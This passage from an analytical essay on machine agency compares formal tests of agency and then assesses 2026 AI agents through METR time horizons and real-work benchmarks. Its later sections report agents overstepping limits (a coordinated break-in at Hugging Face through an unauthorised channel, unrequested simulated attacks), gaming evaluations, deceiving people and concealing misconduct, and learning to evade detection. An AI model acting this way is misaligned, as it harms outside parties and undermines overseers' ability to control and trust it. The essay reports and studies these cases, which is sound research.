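They claim that every agent belongs to Class III, but not that everything in Class III is an agent. To classify a system, they feed it a smoothly alternating input and plot its output against the input. The points fall on fixed lines if the system has no memory, form a loop if it does, and form a slowly drifting loop if its rule is also changing. An electronic component whose resistance depends on past current produced a stable loop, and a version that adjusted its own sensitivity produced a drifting one.

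This scheme classifies thermostats inconsistently. Kagan and colleagues put classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, but bang-bang control is another name for switching fully on and off. Class I also requires that the input can be worked out from the output, and an "on" signal doesn't reveal the temperature. The thermostat in their simulation turns on and off on a fixed schedule regardless of its input, so it behaves more like a timer.

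In digital systems, the line between the two higher classes depends on what one calls memory. The thermostat that learns whether it controls a heater or a cooler fits either class, depending on how we describe it. It belongs in Class II if we say it has a fixed rule, cold XOR S, and a memory, S. It belongs in Class III if we say it has two rules, "on when cold" and "on when warm", and switches between them because of what happened when it acted. The same is true of G in the general formula. If we treat Tₜ as part of the machine's state, the machine follows one fixed rule throughout. So if this condition is necessary for agency, gates with a little memory can meet it.

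### Whether the choice of frame is arbitrary

Every test so far has depended on a choice that somebody made before applying it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, treat adaptation as a separate condition, and argue that each one requires a prior commitment:

- Boundary: someone using a stick to feel the way may or may not include the stick.
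- Source of action: the answer depends on which causal variables one includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own method.
- Goal: a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, so one needs a principle for dismissing trivial goals.
- Adaptation: a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, and not adaptive if only a change of rule counts.

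Abel and colleagues call a set of such commitments a reference frame, and conclude that a system has agency only relative to one. Their argument is philosophical, and they say a formal proof has yet to be found. Kagan and colleagues object that agency would then be a property of someone's perspective, not of the system.

That objection goes too far. A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but once we choose the ground, the speed is a fact about the train and the ground. Likewise, once we define the system as the thermostat without its designers and replace the heater with a cooler, whether the thermostat adapts does not depend on us. Abel and colleagues also overstate their case when they call the choice of frame arbitrary. Needing a frame does not make all frames equally good, and they themselves suggest that predictive power might help us choose one. Barandiaran and colleagues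 would add that a living cell defines its own boundary.

### Which tests gates can pass

| Test | An ordinary thermostat | What a circuit needs to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Borderline | Behaviour that a goal explains better than a table of reactions |
| Kenton and colleagues | Fails, unless one includes its designers | A record of what its actions do, and a policy that makes good use of it |
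| MacDermott and colleagues | Can reach the top score | Reliably better choices than chance would produce |
| Kagan and colleagues | Class I or II, so it fails | Stored bits that change how it responds |

Gates and memory can supply everything in the last column, at least for small problems. Someone who thinks gates are too simple to support any kind of agency would have to reject all four tests for a reason other than their results.

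Several critics object to testing for agency by predicting a machine's behaviour from a goal. Halpern argues that such predictions do not show that the machine decides anything. Searle would say that a circuit can pass such a test without understanding its symbols, and Baker would say that it can pass without having a first-person perspective.

Jaeger and Barandiaran would object that the tests accept goals from any source, so a thermostat's set temperature counts as much as a bacterium's need for food. Their own standard can also be tested, by checking whether a system makes and repairs its own parts. Every thermostat, including the one that learns, fails this test.

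## Judging the agency of AI systems in use

Most AI agents in use at the end of 2026 are language models that run in a loop with tools such as a web browser. Like the lamp-seeking robot, they are state machines built from logic gates, but their size makes the formal tests of agency hard to run on them. There is better evidence about how long they can work without direction, whether they pursue goals that nobody set, and how much they depend on people.

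### What a time horizon measures

The best-known figures on working without direction come from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a time horizon, which is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed with a certain reliability. "Length" here means the time a human expert needs. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages their successful times. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve, which we can write as:

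P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model should succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

METR stresses that a model's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not running time, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

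METR's time horizon is indirect evidence of behavioural autonomy. Each step of a long task, such as debugging a complicated program, depends on how the earlier steps turned out, so an agent that finishes the task alone has pursued a goal through changing circumstances. But METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have complete instructions and a result that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and vaguer standards. The human experts also start without knowledge of the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers.

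### Horizons too long to measure

In January 2026 METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that the tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

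A different problem arose in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, either by exploiting faults in the test or by using strategies that the task prohibited. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic software. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
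|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR can measure |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. They also measure different things: the lowest is the length of task the model can do as instructed, and the highest is the length it can pass by any means. An employer would care about the first, but a company whose systems could obstruct the agent might care more about the second.

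Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, but they fit the earlier trend.

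### Results outside the benchmark

The November update also included tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and much less well where success is hard to define or slow to confirm.

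Agents succeed less often in real work than the time horizons suggest. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated how often agents completed tasks on their own for the company's researchers. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by the kind of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

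With b set to 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon should succeed at about 87% of six-hour tasks, far more often than OpenAI's agents did. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's researchers did not all use the newest model and METR's curve may be steeper or shallower. Still, it supports Naam's claim in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolating from benchmarks greatly overstates what agents can do in real research. He adds that the gap has been widening. But progress on real work has not been slow, since the success rate of OpenAI's agents on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

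AI agents did poorly in two other tests run outside the AI companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis tested agents in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, and *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best agent scored 12%. *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (Tamindir, 2026) adds that agents had up to eight hours for each task and that none scored above zero in law. Safety filters lowered some scores by blocking work in biology and cybersecurity. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models at the research organisation Epoch AI, using the organisation's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even the two that led its general ranking of AI capabilities.

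Low scores on difficult work show limited competence, not a lack of agency. A trainee lawyer who can't yet draft a contract alone is still an agent. But limited competence reduces how long people can leave an AI agent unsupervised and expect a usable result.

Anthropic publishes a figure that seems to measure autonomy more directly. In September 2026 it announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The category covers work Claude does under human supervision and excludes full autonomy. Anthropic produced the figure itself and acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings.

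Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four outside researchers, from METR, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that the company was improving its models' scores on well-specified tests about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. But staff told them that the help was mainly "AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions", according to a passage quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR would not have been surprised by a true rate between 1.3 and three times the old one. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so nobody else can check the estimate.

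### Mumford's comparison with children

The mathematician David Mumford, who has also worked on computer vision, offers an explanation for poor judgment in AI agents. In the essay *AIs and Humans with Agency*, Mumford (2026) argues that language models do not yet have agency, which he defines as the power to act in the real world. He thinks agency in an office requires making plans with colleagues and working out what they want and feel.

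People take about 20 years to develop these abilities. At around four or five, children begin to understand that others have minds, to remember sequences of events from their own lives and to imagine future ones. They can then play cooperatively, which Mumford compares to working well with colleagues. More complicated planning, with subplans and alternatives, develops in adolescence. The brain changes on a similar timetable. Myelin, the insulation that long nerve fibres need to work properly, forms rapidly in the first five years and again in adolescence. It insulates, among other connections, those between the frontal lobe, which handles planning, and the areas behind it that process the senses. Mumford thinks a language model resembles a brain without a frontal lobe.

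Mumford's examples are agents that acted without understanding the people around them. OpenClaw, a personal assistant that needs access to all its user's devices, sometimes deleted important files or answered emails in the wrong tone. When Anthropic put Claude in charge of an office shop, an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and Claude ordered a supply of them. Mumford writes that this bankrupted the shop's account, but Anthropic's report describes only a loss.

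Mumford proposes a design that he calls a Shesha architecture, after a many-headed serpent in Hindu mythology. A single language model would serve as the body, and each head would be a planning module that learns one job as an apprentice, keeping a record of its mistakes. He doubts that deep learning is suited to planning and suggests that JEPA, an approach by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, might do better. In JEPA, a network compresses what it observes into a few important features and learns to predict how actions will change them. Mumford admits that training data for social situations would be hard to find, and thinks novels are the closest thing to simulations of them.

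The weak results on METR's judgment tasks fit Mumford's account, but they do not show that agents need a human childhood. He describes five-year-olds as full-fledged agents although their plans are rudimentary, so the later years must add competence rather than agency. OpenClaw's deletions were foolish, but they were still actions in the real world. Mumford also does not think digital hardware is the obstacle. He follows the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that brains and machines must solve the same problems and that either silicon or brain tissue can carry out the solution.

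### Agents that went beyond their assignments

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. METR investigated and published a report in August. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

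The UK government's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in a simulation. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra without the cybersecurity safeguards that OpenAI includes in the public version. The Next Web reported in September that the model completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may attempt such attacks more often, or it may only succeed more often when it tries.

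Smaller violations are common. In SemiAnalysis's tests, models broke at least one task rule in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials, according to Tamindir. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to deceive people or get around restrictions. In some of these, it tried to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misconduct.

### Misguided obedience or goals of their own

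On one reading, the agents in these cases were pursuing their assigned tasks but went wrong in how they did it. The agents in the July evaluation had instructions to do well, and learning about the scorer could help them do that. They would then resemble the boat that circled for points instead of finishing the race. METR thinks the wording of instructions can influence how often models cheat, which suggests that some violations come from unclear or badly chosen limits.

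The other reading is that the incidents show a kind of goal-directedness that earlier systems lacked. The agents overcame obstacles, found a way to communicate and worked together over several days, although nobody had planned these steps. Assuming that they wanted a better score makes sense of this behaviour in a way that a list of permitted operations does not. By Dennett's standard, that is a good reason to attribute goals to them. The attempts to conceal misconduct are perhaps stronger evidence of goals than the attack, since they suggest that the model took account of what its overseers would object to. But training that penalises only the cheating it detects could also teach a model to hide its cheating, without giving it any further aim.

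These readings are compatible. Nobody set the break-in as a goal, so the agents chose that means themselves, but apparently for the sake of a score, which was a goal somebody had assigned. The incident is therefore strong evidence of behavioural autonomy but weak evidence of self-determined agency. Around 500 of the agents did not join, which also counts against the view that the attack expressed one fixed purpose they all shared.

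Researchers could further separate the readings by repeating the evaluation inside a simulation and telling some of the agents exactly how the scorer works. If those agents left the simulated company alone, their interest in the scorer would have been only a means to a better result. If they attacked the company anyway, even when doing so lost them points, it would be harder to say that they were just doing their assignment.

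Good behaviour will be hard to interpret too. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI noticed, because this suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed more dangerous tendencies. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. So a drop in the number of incidents might mean that agents had stopped pursuing unassigned ends or had become better at hiding it.

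### How far agents depend on people

Today's agents depend completely on people for power and hardware. People build the chips, run the data centres and pay the bills, and an agent soon stops if nobody pays for it. The bills can be large. In SemiAnalysis's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 cost an average of about $51 per task. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI had agent usage worth $2,400 a day at the prices outside customers pay.

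People normally decide which files, accounts and tools an agent can use, but in July the agents got into systems that nobody had opened to them, even though they depended on OpenAI's computers to run. OpenAI could have shut them down at any moment, but it did not find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

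People also depend on machines. Mumford borrows the computer scientist Edward Lee's idea that the two live in obligate symbiosis, in which neither can sustain itself alone, like cows and the bacteria that digest grass for them. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. A company in that position can still switch its agents off, but it would lose a lot by doing so.

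In the online exchange about the simulated woman and her blankets, a commenter asked what would convince the critic of computational theories that language models can defend themselves wilfully. The commenter mentioned the users who campaigned to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o available, and suspected that the critic would always credit the humans who cared about the model, as long as any were on its side. The critic's colleague similarly worried that the critic could always point to some remaining human help unless machines replaced the whole world economy, because only then could an AI system be fully independent of people.

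If agency requires complete independence, no experiment in the near future could count against the sceptic, and no person would qualify as an agent either. A fairer test would measure how independent a system is, for example by checking whether an agent that loses its account or funding can replace it without help.

The colleague thought that the critic's view might at least imply a prediction about Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs benchmark in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. The agent has to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and deal with complaints, and its score is the money it has at the end. Someone who thinks that programs with nothing at stake cannot look after their interests for long should expect the business to fail. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with about $8,000 on average, partly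 by misleading suppliers and promising refunds that it did not pay.

This result counts against the prediction that an agent will lose track of its aims over a long period. It provides little evidence about self-maintenance, because bankruptcy in the simulation would not have harmed the program, and the money could not pay for its electricity. A stronger test would let an agent earn real money and require it to buy its own computing time, so that it would stop running if it could not pay.

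The table compares what several positions predict with what happened.

| Position | What it predicts | What the evidence of 2026 shows |
|---|---|---|
| Logic gates are too simple to pursue goals | No agent will finish a long task alone | METR's results contradict it |
| Calderonio: programs only execute what people start | A person will have started every run | True of the cases above, but it would be true of almost any behaviour after the start |
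| Fortnow: apparent goals come from training | Agents will pursue what training rewarded | The interest in the scorer fits, but so would a real desire that came from training |
| Jaeger: only systems that produce themselves have their own goals | Agents may imitate purposes but will not make their own parts | Agents do not make their own parts, and the incidents do not test the rest |
| Programs are too "stuck in simulation" to defend themselves | Agents will do little to protect the hardware they run on | Agents acted effectively on outside systems, but apparently for a score and not to protect themselves |
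| Martela: some agents have goals and alternatives | Assuming goals will help to predict what agents do | The incidents fit, though people mostly explained them afterwards |
| Mumford: agents lack social understanding | Agents will do badly where work depends on judgment and other people | The low scores for judgment fit, although success on real research tasks is rising |

Most of the sceptical positions in the table remain tenable because they imply few predictions about behaviour, so better benchmarks are unlikely to settle them. They may still be correct, since a claim about whose goals an agent pursues need not be a claim about what it will do next.

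### Why harm and blame need different tests

It made no difference to the people who run Hugging Face whether the agents had goals of their own. The damage an agent can do depends on what it can reach, how long it can keep going and how well it gets round obstacles, which are all aspects of behavioural autonomy. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can cause enormous damage though no one supposes that it wants to. A company that left its agents unsupervised because they were "only executing code" would be treating a claim about self-determined agency as evidence of safety.

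Researchers have therefore proposed ways to grade the autonomy of AI systems without deciding whether they are really agents. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel rate a system separately on its autonomy, its efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals and the generality of its skills. A Go program can be highly autonomous within the game but scores low on generality, while a chatbot without tools is general but can do little on its own. The two systems call for different precautions, and a single scale from "tool" to "agent" would hide this.

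Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), grade an agent by the role it leaves to its user:

| Level | The user's role | Example for an agent that writes software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent share the planning and the coding |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for preferences |
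| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only before risky steps |
| 5 | Observer | The user can watch and stop the agent, but not steer it |

In this scheme, the level is a choice that developers make, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can work at level 1, and a much less capable one at level 5. The levels are useful for deciding how much freedom to give an agent, but the agent may not behave as designed. OpenAI designed its July evaluation to keep the agents isolated, but they did not stay isolated. Anyone who grades such a system would need to record both the autonomy its developers intended and the autonomy it showed.

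In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap", which occurs when a machine causes harm and nobody had enough control over it to be fairly held responsible. Calderonio thinks the gap is much smaller than it seems. If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, the commander who activated it did so by choice and could foresee that it might make mistakes. In his view, all the commander's control now lies in that activation, the last relevant human decision before the harm. He adds that responsibility normally passes to someone who accepts a delegated task, but he thinks a program cannot accept one, so responsibility stays with the person who started the program.

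This is a convincing reason not to let people use their machines to avoid blame. But people can foresee that something may go wrong without foreseeing what. Someone who starts a routine evaluation is less to blame for a break-in at another company than someone who ignored a warning that it might happen. The person who starts the system may also know less about the risks than those who designed it or were supposed to isolate it. And the last human decision is not always the one that matters. In the GPT-4 test, the TaskRabbit worker willingly solved the CAPTCHA after the testers had started the program, but we don't blame the worker, because GPT-4 had lied.

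Self-determined agency may matter for deciding whether we could ever blame the machine itself. Blame usually assumes that an action reflects what the agent cares about, so it would make little sense to resent a system whose every aim belonged to somebody else. But having its own goals would not be enough to make a system blameworthy. A dog that bites a visitor acts on its own impulses, but we hold the owner responsible because the dog cannot understand the reasons against biting.

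Moral status might also depend on self-determined agency. Something has moral status if how we treat it matters for its own sake. If Jaeger is right that only self-producing systems have anything at stake, switching off one of today's agents does not wrong it. Many philosophers instead connect moral status with the ability to suffer, and on that view neither sense of autonomy would determine whether a system has it. A newborn baby, for example, has few goals and can do almost nothing for itself, but hardly anyone doubts that how we treat it matters.
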